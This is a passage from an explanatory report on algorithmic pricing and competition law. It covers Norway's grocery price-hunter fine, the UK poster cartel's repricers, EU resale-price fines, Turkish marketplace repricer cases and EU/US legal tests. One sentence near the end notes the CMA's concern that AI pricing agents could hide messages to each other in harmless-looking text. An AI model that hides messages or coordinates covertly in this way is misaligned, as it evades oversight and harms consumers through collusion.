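A regulator that looks only for punishment would miss higher prices that result from differences in speed alone. Brown and MacKay suggest some remedies that the OECD also considered in 2017, including limits on how software responds to rivals' prices and on how often retailers can change their own. They add that regulators could restrict the automated collection of rivals' prices, which would take away the information that A and B use to respond.

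## Supermarkets and electronic shelf labels

Supermarkets automated their pricing later than online sellers because staff had to collect rivals' prices by hand and replace paper labels one at a time. Electronic shelf labels are digital price tags that a shop can change remotely, so staff don't have to replace them when prices change. Norway's three big grocery chains made it easier to collect rivals' prices by letting each other's staff scan them in their shops. The Norwegian Competition Authority fined the chains 4.9 billion kroner (about €420 million) for this in 2024, and a court was still hearing their challenge in early December 2026.

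### Why shops were slower to automate

Online sellers use software to read rivals' prices from web pages, but a supermarket chain had to send somebody to the rival's shop. In Norway, Coop's staff wrote down competitors' prices on paper until 2011, according to *Vedtak V2024-4* (2024), a decision by the Norwegian competition authority, Konkurransetilsynet. Norgesgruppen, the country's largest grocery group, bought its data from the research firm Nielsen. Nielsen collected prices in the first two weeks of a period, and Norgesgruppen didn't receive them until the third week.

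Changing the shop's own prices was slow too. Walmart said in June 2024 that its stores carried more than 120,000 products, and that electronic labels cut the time for a price change from up to two days to a few minutes. It planned to have the labels in 2,300 US stores by 2026.

Adoption has varied widely between countries. In 2018 the CMA recorded trials of electronic labels at Tesco, Sainsbury's and Morrisons in the UK. By then the labels were standard at several Norwegian chains. The discount chain Rema 1000 told the Norwegian authority that all its shops had them from autumn 2012. At Norgesgruppen's discount chain, Kiwi, the share of sales from products with electronic labels went from zero in 2013 to 100% in 2014. Its Meny supermarkets reached 100% in 2015 and its Spar shops in 2018.

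### What the labels are used for

A shop can use electronic labels to mark down food that is close to its expiry date. These markdowns depend on the shop's own stock, so they have little to do with collusion. Using the labels to match a rival's price matters more for collusion, because it shortens the time in which a price cut wins customers. A shop can also use them to raise prices when demand is high, for instance by charging more for ice cream on a hot afternoon. This use has worried American shoppers and politicians most.

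There is little sign so far that electronic shelf labels have led to surge pricing in supermarkets. Ioannis Stamatopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared prices from 2019 to 2024 at a US grocery chain, before and after it installed the labels. Before the change, about 0.005% of products, or one in 20,000, had a temporary price increase on any given day. Afterwards the share rose by only 0.0006 percentage points. Walmart has said that it will not use its labels to change prices from hour to hour.

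The study is good evidence against surge pricing at that chain, but it was not designed to detect tacit collusion. If a chain used its labels to follow a rival's price increase within the hour and then kept the new price, the increase would last, unlike a surge price.

*The Pricing Strategies of Online Grocery Retailers* (2021), by Diego Aparicio, Zachary Metzman and Roberto Rigobon, compares the prices of identical products at leading US online grocers and in ordinary supermarkets. The online grocers used algorithms to change prices very often and by tiny amounts, and to set different prices in different delivery areas. They often matched competitors' prices, but their price changes were less synchronised than those in physical shops. These patterns alone cannot show whether the grocers were competing or tacitly colluding.

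Charging shoppers different prices for the same item is a separate concern. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two US non-profit groups, published a test in which 437 volunteers looked up groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three quarters of the products had more than one price at the same shop at the same time, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said these were price experiments that did not use personal data, and ended them later that month. New York already required sellers to disclose personalised prices. After the Instacart tests, state politicians proposed stricter laws for groceries, including a bill backed by Maryland's governor, Wes Moore. None of this involves coordination between rivals, and extensive personalised pricing would probably make coordination harder.

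### How Norway's chains came to scan each other's shelves

Norgesgruppen, Coop and Rema account for about 95% of Norwegian grocery sales. Until 2007 Nielsen sent them and a fourth chain, Ica, weekly reports of one another's prices. Nielsen stopped after Norway's competition authority warned that the reports could harm competition.

In 2010 the chains agreed on an industry standard for advertisements that compared prices. It allowed them to visit each other's shops to document those comparisons. They soon disagreed about how many prices a visitor could collect, and some shops turned rivals' staff away. Norgesgruppen called extensive price collection in its shops "completely unacceptable".

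The chains settled the dispute in January 2011. Each could send two people with hand scanners to a rival's shop for one working day a week. In August 2012 the chains changed the limit to 20 hours per shop per week. If a shop still refused to let the visitors in, their chain cited the agreement.

Norwegians call these visitors price hunters. All three chains hired more of them over the following years, and eventually each chain collected the price of every product in its rivals' shops at least once a day, and more often for selected products.

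### Why the authority objected

The authority objected to the chains' agreement on access because it let each chain expect its rivals to notice and follow any price change quickly. This made price cuts less attractive and price increases less risky. The authority did not accuse the chains of agreeing on prices.

The earlier example of two shops, with a cost of 8 and 100 customers a day between them, illustrates both effects. If both charge 12 and one cuts its price to 11, its profit rises by 100 a day until the other follows, after which each earns 50 a day less than at 12. If both charge 11 and one raises its price to 12, its profit falls by 150 a day until the other follows, after which it earns 50 a day more than at 11.

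| When the rival follows | Gain from the cut before the rival follows | Time until that gain is gone | Loss from the increase before the rival follows | Time until that loss is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 700 | 14 days | 1,050 | 21 days |
| After 3 hours | about 13 | 6 hours | about 19 | 9 hours |

Real shoppers don't all switch shops over a single price, so the actual gains and losses would be smaller. But the example shows that a rival can remove most of the reason to cut prices by copying every change, without starting a price war.

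Konkurransetilsynet found that all three chains usually followed each other's price changes, both up and down. Because they learned of each other's prices quickly, a chain could also try a price increase and withdraw it if the others did not follow. Staff used the word "signalling" for changing prices to tell rivals that they wanted higher prices. The OECD had imagined software doing something similar at night, but in this case managers did it with ordinary shelf prices.

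Newspapers in Norway regularly compare the cost of a basket of groceries, and the discount chains compete to win these comparisons. When rivals copied a price cut at once, it did less to improve a chain's result, which further weakened the incentive to cut prices.

The authority found that the agreement did not make customers better informed. The chains used only a small part of the data in advertisements, and they could have made those advertisements without the agreement. Norway's consumer council launched a public alternative in August 2017, an app that compared grocery prices using data from the three chains, but the price comparison lasted only a week.

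### People with scanners, not learning algorithms

The chains in this case relied mainly on people. Employees walked along the shelves with scanners, and emails that the authority seized show managers discussing which price changes to follow. In February 2012 a Coop employee suggested holding a weekly "war council" on prices. Scanners made it faster to collect prices, and electronic labels let the chains change their own prices without reprinting anything. Rema told the authority in 2016 that the labels had made it easier to change prices quickly.

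The Norwegian Competition Authority redacted most details of the chains' pricing systems from the public version of its decision, so it is unclear to what extent software calculated the new prices. But its reasoning does not depend on software. According to its *Coop, Norgesgruppen and Rema fined 4.9 billion NOK*, rivals followed price cuts within "hours or minutes", which is close to the reaction time the CMA expected from pricing algorithms.

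The case therefore supports the early warning that close mutual monitoring can weaken price competition in a concentrated market. It also suggests that an algorithm may not be essential for this to happen. The chains had to cooperate because a shop can turn away someone who comes to scan its prices. Where prices are public online, a retailer can often collect them without asking anyone, so there may be no agreement for an authority to find.

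Coop argued in its defence that web scrapers (programs that copy prices from websites) and pricing algorithms make prices even more visible than price hunters do. It said that if those were legal, so was using people with scanners, which Norwegian chains needed to do because few groceries were sold online. Konkurransetilsynet replied that the legality of scrapers and algorithms depends on the facts of each case, in particular on whether independent firms have cooperated. It had found cooperation in this case, so the comparison did not help Coop.

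### The chains' defence

The chains said they had only agreed not to obstruct one another, and that each decided for itself which prices to collect, how often, and what to do with them. Norgesgruppen added that a shelf price is a public offer to any customer and that watching competitors is normal business. Rema argued that a discount chain cannot credibly claim to be cheap unless it knows what its rivals charge. All three pointed out that the authority had known about the price hunters for years without objecting.

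The chains argued that without the agreement they would have let price hunters in anyway, because each wanted access to the others' shops. The authority answered that before the agreement they had thrown each other's staff out. It also refused to compare the agreement with a tacit understanding that would have had the same effect, because any cartel could then claim that it would have coordinated without an agreement. The chains could not have got the same information by buying every product and reading its price off the receipt, because that would have cost too much.

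The evidence on actual prices is less clear. Coop said that the authority had relied on theory about incentives instead of measuring effects, and cited an analysis by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. Norgesgruppen's lawyer argued that margins fell throughout the period (Kausland and Litland, 2026, *Prisjegersaken starter i Gulating lagmannsrett i dag*). Falling margins don't rule out harm, because they might have fallen further if the chains had known less about each other. But the authority gave no estimate of how much shoppers had overpaid when it announced the fine.

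Some of the seized emails fit both accounts. In February 2013 Kiwi's managing director told its shops that Rema was watching them closely and matching or beating Kiwi's new prices as soon as they appeared. The email describes a hard fight to be the cheapest, but also a rival that responded so quickly that Kiwi had little time to benefit from a price cut.

### The fine and the appeals

In December 2020 the authority provisionally proposed fines of 21 billion kroner because it believed that the chains' agreement restricted competition in both purpose and effect. In January 2024 it dropped the claim about purpose after losing another case about the exchange of current prices, according to adeb.no's *The Norwegian Competition Authority fines Norway's three leading grocery chains*. It then had to show that the agreement had actually weakened competition, which is harder to prove.

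The final decision, in August 2024, covered the period from January 2011 to the authority's surprise inspections in April 2018. The authority fined Norgesgruppen 2.31 billion kroner, Coop 1.32 billion and Rema 1.29 billion, and ordered them to end the cooperation.

The chains appealed to Norway's Competition Appeals Tribunal, where a panel of three lawyers and two economists unanimously upheld the decision and the fines in August 2025. According to Konkurransetilsynet's *Dagligvarerapport 2025* (2026), the tribunal objected to close competitors cooperating on price collection, not to price collection itself. It found that the cooperation put upward pressure on prices and that the chains had no legitimate reason for it.

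The chains sued the state in November 2025, and the Gulating Court of Appeal in Bergen began hearing the case on 12 October 2026. A lawyer for the state said that shops may watch each other's prices but that the monitoring had become almost industrial in scale and frequency (Olaisen and Sandøy, 2026, *Matkjedenes prisjegere i retten*). The chains maintain that price hunters lowered prices.

The chains withdrew from the access rule in November 2020, but their price hunters still check prices by buying goods in rivals' shops. One food bank receives 50 to 60 kilograms of these purchases a day. According to *Iskolde midt i retssag* (Madsen, 2026), Coop advertised in autumn 2026 for two employees to record prices with digital tools, but would not say whether they would visit competitors. The hearing is due to end on 17 December 2026.

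## Cases brought over pricing software in online retail

Competition authorities in the US, the UK and the EU have punished companies for fixing prices with the help of software, but in each case people had first made a deal or a threat. Sellers of posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing software to carry out the agreement. In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics manufacturers €111 million for pressing online discounters to raise their prices. Other retailers' software then followed those increases. Turkey's competition authority investigated the repricing software that three marketplaces offered their sellers, and found no agreement between sellers. Two of the marketplaces removed a price-matching option, and the authority cleared the third, Amazon. None of these cases involved an algorithm that had learned to collude by itself.

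### The poster sellers

The British poster cartel grew out of a quarrel between a supplier and its customer. GB eye, a company in Sheffield, produced posters under licence from entertainment companies and sports clubs. Trod, an online toy retailer in Birmingham, bought some of them to resell. In about March 2010 GB eye began selling directly on Amazon's UK site, and Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it. The CMA's decision on the cartel, *Case 50223* (2016), quotes emails that show what happened next.

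Trod was GB eye's largest independent online customer, so a GB eye employee first tried to placate it by easing off on price cuts. GB eye's orders fell from 416 on one Monday to 231 on the next. The employee and a senior manager at Trod then agreed that neither company would undercut the other on Amazon UK, which was less costly for GB eye. In March 2011 the employee told colleagues that the two companies would aim for the same price, "put prices up and share the sales".

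Trod and GB eye began by setting prices by hand on about 30 products, and each soon suspected the other of cheating. GB eye raised its prices and found that Trod's were still slightly lower. It then cut a few prices again to test whether Trod's software was still undercutting it, and it was. Trod apologised and explained that its program had failed to save a setting.

Daily checks were also impractical for GB eye, whose products appeared on about 16,000 Amazon pages. Trod had told GB eye's employee about repricers, so he bought one. On 14 April 2011, the day it went live, he reported that GB eye now charged the same as Trod on 99% of its listings.

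#### How two ordinary repricers kept the agreement

The companies used different repricing programs. GB eye's repricer normally undercut the cheapest seller, at first by 25p, without going below GB eye's own minimum price. GB eye added an exception so that the program matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest. Trod's repricer adjusted prices every 15 minutes and had an "ignore list" of sellers it would not undercut. Trod put GB eye on the list.

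The table shows how these settings worked together. The prices in the first two rows come from an example that GB eye gave the CMA, with the original 25p undercut applied.

| Other sellers on the page | What the repricers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trod charges £3.99 and nobody is cheaper | GB eye's matched Trod | Both charge £3.99 |
| Trod charges £3.99 and a third seller charges £3.75 | GB eye's undercut the third seller | GB eye charges £3.50, and Trod may undercut the third seller too |
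| There are no other sellers | Trod's had nobody to undercut and could rise to Trod's maximum price, and GB eye's followed | Both charge Trod's maximum, unless GB eye's own maximum is lower |

The third row was the worst for customers, because one seller's maximum could become the price for both. The companies also negotiated over their maximums. In June 2011 Trod complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap, since Trod's own maximum was £5.09 including shipping. GB eye's employee replied that the most the company charged was £4.24, on its own website, but agreed to raise its maximum on Amazon.

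In August 2012 a change to Amazon's data feed stopped GB eye's repricing software from recognising Trod, so the software began undercutting Trod again. Trod sometimes retaliated by taking GB eye off its ignore list. That October, GB eye's employee asked why he would want to upset the balance when he knew that Trod would respond by undercutting GB eye and taking sales from it. In theory, the same threat of retaliation sustains tacit collusion, although these two companies had an explicit agreement.

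When the CMA set Trod's fine, it counted the use of repricers against the company because they made cheating on the agreement harder. That is probably right about deliberate cheating. But the emails show that repricers sometimes cut prices by accident, and the other company then had to work out whether the cut was deliberate. The two managers could resolve this by phone and email. Sellers colluding tacitly could not, so a software fault might start a price war between them.

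#### Discovery and penalties

The first charges came in the US in April 2015, when prosecutors accused David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster seller, of fixing prices on Amazon from about September 2013 to January 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the case was the department's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce. Topkins and other sellers had adopted particular pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and wrote code to make the software follow their agreement. The law firm Cadwalader described the software as commercially available and run according to rules the seller sets.

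Topkins agreed to plead guilty, pay a $20,000 fine and help with the investigation. The maximum penalty for an individual was ten years in prison and a fine of at least $1 million. A grand jury indicted Trod in August 2015, and the company later pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy over the same months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters*.

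The CMA learned of the British agreement when GB eye applied for leniency in July 2015, three months after the charge against Topkins became public. Leniency spares the first member of a cartel to confess from punishment. In December the CMA searched Trod's premises, while British police searched them for the American authorities.

Trod admitted the infringement in July 2016, and the CMA calculated its fine as follows:

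1. It took 26% of Trod's annual sales of posters and frames on Amazon UK, which it estimated at between £200,000 and £400,000.
2. It multiplied the result by 4.25, because the cartel had lasted about four and a quarter years.
3. It added 15% for the involvement of senior management and took off 5% for cooperation.
4. It reduced the total by roughly half, to £204,214, because the full amount would have been far more than Trod's annual profit.
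5. It took off another 20% because Trod had settled, which left £163,371.

GB eye paid no fine. Trod had by then gone into administration and stopped trading, so the penalty that mattered most may have been the one on its managing director, Daniel Aston. In December 2016 he undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016).

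The CMA did not have to show how much customers had overpaid, because it found that the agreement had the *object* of restricting competition, which is enough to break UK law whatever the effect on prices. GB eye's software supplier had helped to configure the repricer. The CMA considered whether to investigate the supplier's role but decided that this was not a priority.

### The electronics manufacturers

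The European Commission's decisions of July 2018 concerned resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer dictates the price, or the minimum price, at which retailers sell its products. They did not involve any agreement between competing shops. Resale price maintenance is illegal in the EU, but before these decisions the Commission had not fined anyone for it since 2003, according to Cooley's *European Commission Fines Consumer Electronics Manufacturers €111 Million for Online Pricing Restrictions* (2018).

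The four manufacturers were Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer, and the products included kitchen appliances, notebook computers, headphones and hair dryers. Roschier's *Commission fines Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer* (2018) explains that all four tracked retailers' prices and intervened when a shop ignored the recommended price. Engadget's *EU fines Asus, Philips and others for online price fixing* (2018) reported that sophisticated monitoring tools let them step in soon after a price fell. Retailers that refused to cooperate faced threats or sanctions, such as a halt to deliveries.

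The pressure fell mostly on shops with low prices, but the Commission found that its effect usually spread to other retailers. Competition Policy International's *EU Commission Fines Asus, Philips, Pioneer for Breaching EU Antitrust Rules* quotes the Commission's explanation that many retailers, "including the biggest online retailers", used algorithms that automatically adapted their prices to those of competitors.

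Suppose a manufacturer recommends €50 for a kettle. A discounter sells it for €40, and four larger shops have set their software to match the discounter, so all five charge €40. If the manufacturer threatens to stop supplying the discounter, and the discounter raises its price to €50, the software will raise the other four shops' prices to €50 too, even though the manufacturer never contacted them.

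The result depends on the exact rule. If the four shops match the lowest price among all five, they will keep each other at €40 even after the discounter raises its price again. The manufacturer would then have to contact every shop, or catch the discounter's price cut before the others copy it. Monitoring software makes the second option more realistic, but it has to be faster than the shops' repricers.

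The Commission's description of these retailers can be consistent with its own survey, in which only about 11% of online retailers automated any price changes in response to rivals. The biggest sellers may have been among the 11%, and a few large shops can account for much of the market.

The fines reflected discounts for cooperation with the Commission:

| Manufacturer | Fine |
|---|---|
| Asus | €63.5 million |
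| Philips | €29.8 million |
| Pioneer | €10.1 million |
| Denon & Marantz | €7.7 million |

Pioneer had also restricted sales across borders. The Commission fined none of the retailers whose software had passed on the higher prices. Their customers were harmed by other companies' infringement, but the retailers themselves had not agreed to anything, and following a competitor's price is normally legal.

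These decisions are better evidence about price-monitoring software than about pricing algorithms. They gave the Commission four examples of a use of monitoring software it had warned about a year earlier. They also show that retailers' algorithms can spread a price increase across a market even when the retailers have no plan to do so.

### Repricers supplied by Turkish marketplaces

The Turkish cases came closest to the scenario that had worried authorities since 2016, because nobody alleged that sellers had met or written to each other. In 2023 Turkey's competition authority was examining complaints that the marketplace Hepsiburada discriminated between sellers when it noticed that Hepsiburada and two other marketplaces, Trendyol and Amazon, offered sellers a repricer. On 19 October that year its decision-making body, the Competition Board, opened investigations into all three.

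#### How the tools worked

In June 2023, Hepsiburada launched a repricer that automated how sellers compete for the Buy Box. According to the Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation Conducted about D-Market Elektronik Hizmetler ve Ticaret AŞ (Hepsiburada) Concluded* (2024), sellers could choose to match the Buy Box price, stay below it or stay above it. Trendyol's tool offered the same choices.

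In April 2020, Amazon became the first marketplace in Turkey to introduce a repricer. The law firm Paksoy's *Turkish Competition Law Newsletter* (2026) describes the tool's four kinds of rule. Sellers also set a minimum and a maximum price.

| Amazon's rule | What the price responded to | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Featured Offer | The Buy Box price | Match, stay above or stay below |
| Competitive Lowest Price | The lowest price on Amazon | Match, stay above or stay below |
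| External Competitor Price | The lowest price outside Amazon | Match or stay below |
| Sold Units | The seller's own sales | Cut the price if sales fall below a chosen level |

The third rule could raise prices as well as lower them. If a seller charged 90 lira on Amazon and the lowest price elsewhere was 100 lira, the "match" option would raise the Amazon price to 100. The fourth rule did not depend on competitors, so it raised no concern about coordination.

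#### Why matching worried the authority

The authority feared that prices would become rigid if many sellers chose to match the Buy Box price. When two sellers match each other's price instead of undercutting it, the price stays where it is.

In a later experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, one-click matching led to the highest prices, which supports the concern that matching can keep prices high. It does not always do so, since it also copies every price cut by a third seller.

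#### What Hepsiburada and Trendyol promised

Both Turkish companies offered commitments, which the Board accepted on 3 October 2024 and made binding. This ended the two investigations without a finding that either company had broken the law.

Hepsiburada agreed to remove the "match" option and to stop sellers from choosing to stay "below" or "above" the Buy Box price by 0% or 0 lira, which would have the same result as matching it. It promised not to make the tool compulsory, not to offer incentives that would have the same effect, and not to consider use of the tool when awarding the Buy Box.

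Trendyol also removed the "match" option and kept its tool voluntary. It agreed that rules would not target specific sellers, according to Mondaq's *Trendyol Commits to Close Investigation*. The poster cartel had relied on such rules, since both repricers treated one named competitor differently from everyone else. Both marketplaces promised not to share data about a seller's use of the tool with other sellers, according to Kolcuoglu Demirkan Kocakli's *Pricing Algorithms Under The Focus Of The Turkish Competition Authority* (2025). Trendyol must also train its employees in competition law and report on its compliance every year, with no end date, according to Mondaq's *Competition Trade Quarterly Third Edition 2025* (2025).

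These promises remove the setting most likely to stop a price war. Sellers lose little, because they can still use the setting that starts price wars, which undercuts rivals to win the Buy Box. However, the promises cover only the marketplaces' own tools, not repricers from outside suppliers.

#### Why the Board cleared Amazon

Amazon took part in talks about commitments and then withdrew. It argued that its repricer was optional and good for competition, but said it would close the tool in Turkey anyway, and did so on 11 April 2025. The Board continued the case because closing a tool does not cancel liability for past conduct, and because Amazon had not promised to keep it closed. A week later the Board decided unanimously that Amazon had not broken the law. It published its reasons in early 2026.

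The board cleared Amazon even though the officials who investigated the case had recommended a fine, according to Gide's *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey*.

The Board's main question was whether Amazon had acted as the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Drawing on European, British, Danish and American cases, including the CMA's decision on the poster sellers, it required proof of four things:

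1. A seller shared its pricing strategy with Amazon and expected Amazon to pass it on to another seller.
2. Amazon passed it on.
3. The second seller knew the circumstances in which the first had shared it.
4. The second seller used the information to set its own prices.

That is Paksoy's version of the test. Gürkaynak, Özkanlı Samlı and colleagues list five conditions in *Code, Cartels, and Competition* and trace them to a 2012 ruling on Tesco by a British tribunal. A seller that ticks "match the Buy Box price" does not come close to meeting either version. It gives Amazon an instruction, but its competitors see only the resulting price, which is public. The Board found no direct or indirect contact between sellers.

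Five features of the case led the Board to clear Amazon:

- Sellers could choose whether to use the tool.
- The Board found no agreement or concerted practice between them.
- Each seller set its own rules and price limits.
- Sellers could apply their rules for different lengths of time.
- The software followed fixed rules. It did not learn, and it did not pool competitors' private data.

Süsoy Uygun, Acar and colleagues (2026) report in *Competition Law Bulletin* that the Board also found that too few sellers matched the Buy Box price to make prices rigid, a finding that counted in Amazon's favour.

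The Board rejected one of Amazon's defences. Amazon had only about 6% of the market and claimed that any effect was too small to matter, but the Board considered the conduct close to price-fixing, for which Turkish law makes no exception for small companies.

The distinction between fixed rules and learning is reasonable for proving a case, since anyone can read a fixed rule and see what it does, but it is a weaker guide to harm. The price resets that Musolff studied on Amazon in the US were also fixed rules, and they raised prices. The number of sellers who use a rule and what the rule makes their software do probably matter more than whether the software learns.

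#### The warning about matching on a large scale

The authority's economists studied prices for seven products and 67 sellers on Amazon from January to May 2024. Prices varied between sellers and changed often, and the economists could not confirm any coordination that harmed competition. But they cautioned that sellers had used the tool rarely and with interruptions, so the data could not support a firm conclusion.

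The sample also averaged nearly ten sellers per product, whereas Musolff found clear price increases from resets only where there were fewer than six serious competitors. Products with two or three sellers would have been a better test of whether repricers were raising prices in Turkey.

The economists also warned that matching the Buy Box price carries a much higher risk of rigid prices than staying above or below it, and that the risk grows as more sellers match it.

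A tool that a marketplace has run lawfully for years could therefore become a legal problem as more sellers use it. Paksoy advises marketplaces to track how many sellers use such tools, especially the "match" option.

The three outcomes are an odd combination. Hepsiburada and Trendyol are no longer allowed to offer matching, even though the Board never found that they had broken the law, while Amazon, which has no repricer in Turkey at present, is in principle free to bring its "match" option back. Closing Amazon's repricer may even have left Turkish shoppers paying more, because Amazon withdrew the undercutting rules along with the matching ones. In Musolff's American data, prices usually fell when a seller switched on a repricer.

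### What the authorities could prove

The CMA had a confession and four years of emails, so it could prove the agreement without studying prices. The Commission could prove that manufacturers had pressed retailers to raise prices, but it did not accuse the retailers of colluding with each other. The Turkish authority inspected the offices of all three marketplaces and obtained internal documents but found no contact between Amazon's sellers, so it could only identify a risk. The Norwegian authority's case against the grocery chains also depended on cooperation between people, namely the chains' agreement to let each other's staff scan their shelves.

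The poster sellers' repricing software and the Turkish marketplaces' tools all followed fixed rules. In the electronics cases, the manufacturers' threats were the infringement, and they would have been even if some of the retailers' algorithms had been able to learn.

The absence of a case about learning algorithms is only weak evidence that they do not collude. Authorities won their cases using what people had written, said or confessed, and sellers whose programs separately learned to keep prices high would leave no such record. Even the poster sellers' emails had gaps, and GB eye's employee told the CMA that this was possibly because the software had been working as planned.

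## Whether competition law covers algorithms that align prices without an agreement

In the EU and the US, sellers do not break competition law merely because their software keeps prices high. They break it if they write an agreed price into the software, and they may break it if they give confidential data to a supplier that also sets prices for their rivals. Sellers that independently buy a tool that uses only public prices, or that each run their own learning algorithm, are probably within the law even if customers pay more. The European Commission, the UK's CMA and California have tried to narrow this gap in the law, but none had closed it by December 2026.

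### What an authority has to prove

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anti-competitive agreements and concerted practices. The European Commission restated how the EU courts apply it in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Each firm must decide its own conduct, but it may adapt "intelligently" to what its rivals do or will probably do. It may not have direct or indirect contact with a rival that influences the rival's conduct or reveals the firm's own plans, if the aim or effect is to distort normal competition.

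To prove a concerted practice, an authority must show that firms coordinated, that they then acted on the market, and that the coordination led to their conduct. The last step is usually easy, because if a firm receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market, the authority may presume that the firm used it unless the firm proves otherwise. Disclosure by one firm can be enough, so if a retailer reveals its pricing plans at a meeting and the others say nothing, all of them may be liable.

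Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement and has no such middle category. A complaint in federal court must generally include facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025).

EU law therefore reaches somewhat further, but under both systems a shop may lawfully read a rival's public price and respond to it. Neither system covers cases where prices settle above the competitive level through such responses alone.

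### An agreed rule written into software

The Commission uses the term "collusion by code" when competitors agree on prices or other essential terms and use algorithms to carry out the agreement. It treats this as a cartel whatever the market conditions, so the agreement between the poster sellers on Amazon would clearly have qualified.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a harder case in 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking platform, Eturas. Its administrator sent them a message about a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* (Wiggers, 2026) reports that the court held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement. An agency could avoid liability by publicly objecting, by reporting the matter to the authorities,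 or by showing that it had never received the message or had not read it until some time later.

In its guidelines, the Commission considers Article 101 likely to apply when a firm enters a pricing rule in a shared algorithmic tool, such as a rule to price 5% below a particular competitor. Read literally, this example would cover many ordinary repricers. But it comes from a passage about firms that reveal their plans to competitors, so it makes most sense where other users of the tool can see the rule. Turkey's Competition Board cleared Amazon's repricer in a case where rivals could see only the resulting price. The guidelines do not make clear whether the Commission would do the same.

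### One supplier with rivals' confidential data

Suppose two shops send their daily sales and planned promotions to the same software supplier. Its program uses both sets of data to recommend a price to each shop. Neither shop sees the other's figures, but each receives a price based on them. The Commission says that such an arrangement could amount to collusion between the shops. Who is liable depends on what each party knew:

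- A shop that supplies data is liable if it agreed to or intended their disclosure to rivals, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk.
- A shop that receives the information is liable if it knew of the anti-competitive aims and meant to contribute to them.
- The supplier is liable if it meant to contribute to the common aims and knew what the shops were doing, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

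These conditions are hard to meet when customers know little about the software. Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), a law firm's commentary, notes that a shop may not know which rivals use the same tool or what the supplier does with their data. The firm suggests that knowing less might even be the best way to reduce legal risk. This is a bad incentive because it rewards shops for not asking how their prices are set.

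In September 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice gave companies the opposite advice, telling them to "know what data go in" and to know whether rivals' non-public information feeds into their prices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had revived a private lawsuit against hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common pricing platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed a very high share of its recommendations. The court ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether they were true. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. During the same quarter, the Department of Justice reached a proposed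 settlement with another large landlord in the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A court also let a group of states pursue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

### The same tool, using only public prices

Now suppose the two shops independently rent the same repricer, which reads only the prices on their websites. The Commission states that feeding public data into pricing software is legal. Van Bael & Bellis conclude that this should hold even if wide use of such tools lets competitors increase their margins.

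The answer depends on what counts as public information. Under the guidelines, information is public only if competitors and customers both have ready access to it and the cost of collecting it does not deter them. A price on a web page is normally public. Supermarket shelf prices are harder to classify, because anyone can read one but collecting thousands every day is expensive. Norway's grocery chains could do so only because they let each other's staff into their stores.

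How the shops came to choose the tool also matters. If they agreed to adopt it together, the Commission would treat that as price fixing, even though every price the software read was public. If a salesperson persuaded each shop separately, the competitors may have had no contact at all. A salesperson who promises a shop that its neighbour has already signed up, and that the two programs will not undercut each other, comes closer to breaking the law. An authority could then argue that the supplier had passed a message between the shops.

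An American plaintiff would have similar difficulty. The Atlantic City complaint relied on hotels handing over data they would normally keep from rivals. Two shops whose software reads public prices have shared no such data, so the plaintiff would need other evidence that they had agreed to use the software.

### Separate learning algorithms

The Commission holds a firm responsible for its learning algorithm, which it compares to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control, so a shop cannot escape liability by blaming its software.

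But this answer only helps if the software has done something illegal. A petrol station owner may lawfully watch the sign across the road and match every price cut within minutes. The Commission's principle that pricing practices that are illegal offline are probably illegal online too is no reason to prohibit software from doing the same thing faster and more consistently.

For this reason Van Bael & Bellis argue that worse prices would not be enough to prove an infringement. An authority would have to show some further conduct, and nobody yet knows what would qualify. Communication between the programs might qualify. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the CMA has raised the possibility of AI agents hiding messages in harmless-looking text. If two shops' agents did that, the messages might count as the contact an authority needs, but the authority would still have to connect them to the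 prices.

A firm can also use its prices to signal to competitors. The Commission accepts that a public announcement may be part of a concerted practice, especially if it concerns future intentions that do not commit the firm to its customers. A repricer that raises a seller's price at 3 a.m. to get rivals to raise theirs is harder to classify, because the higher price is a real offer that customers can accept. But if the seller chose that hour because hardly any customers would see the price, an authority could argue that it was meant for competitors. This argument would be stronger against a seller who chose the rule than against one whose algorithm learned it.

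### Rules that do not require an agreement

EU law has a second route. Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, confirm that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. The Commission lists four factors:

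1. The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate.
2. Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
3. Each expects to lose by departing from it.
4. Neither outside competitors nor customers can upset the arrangement.

These closely match the economic theory of tacit collusion. An authority does not have to prove that anyone threatened or carried out retaliation, because the prospect of a return to normal competition may be a sufficient deterrent.

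In a footnote to the official text, the Commission writes that the increasing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It adds that algorithms supplied by online platforms or third parties may help firms coordinate even when their sizes or costs differ, and that artificial intelligence may make rivals' conduct easier to observe. The text does not say that using a shared pricing algorithm is an abuse or proves dominance.

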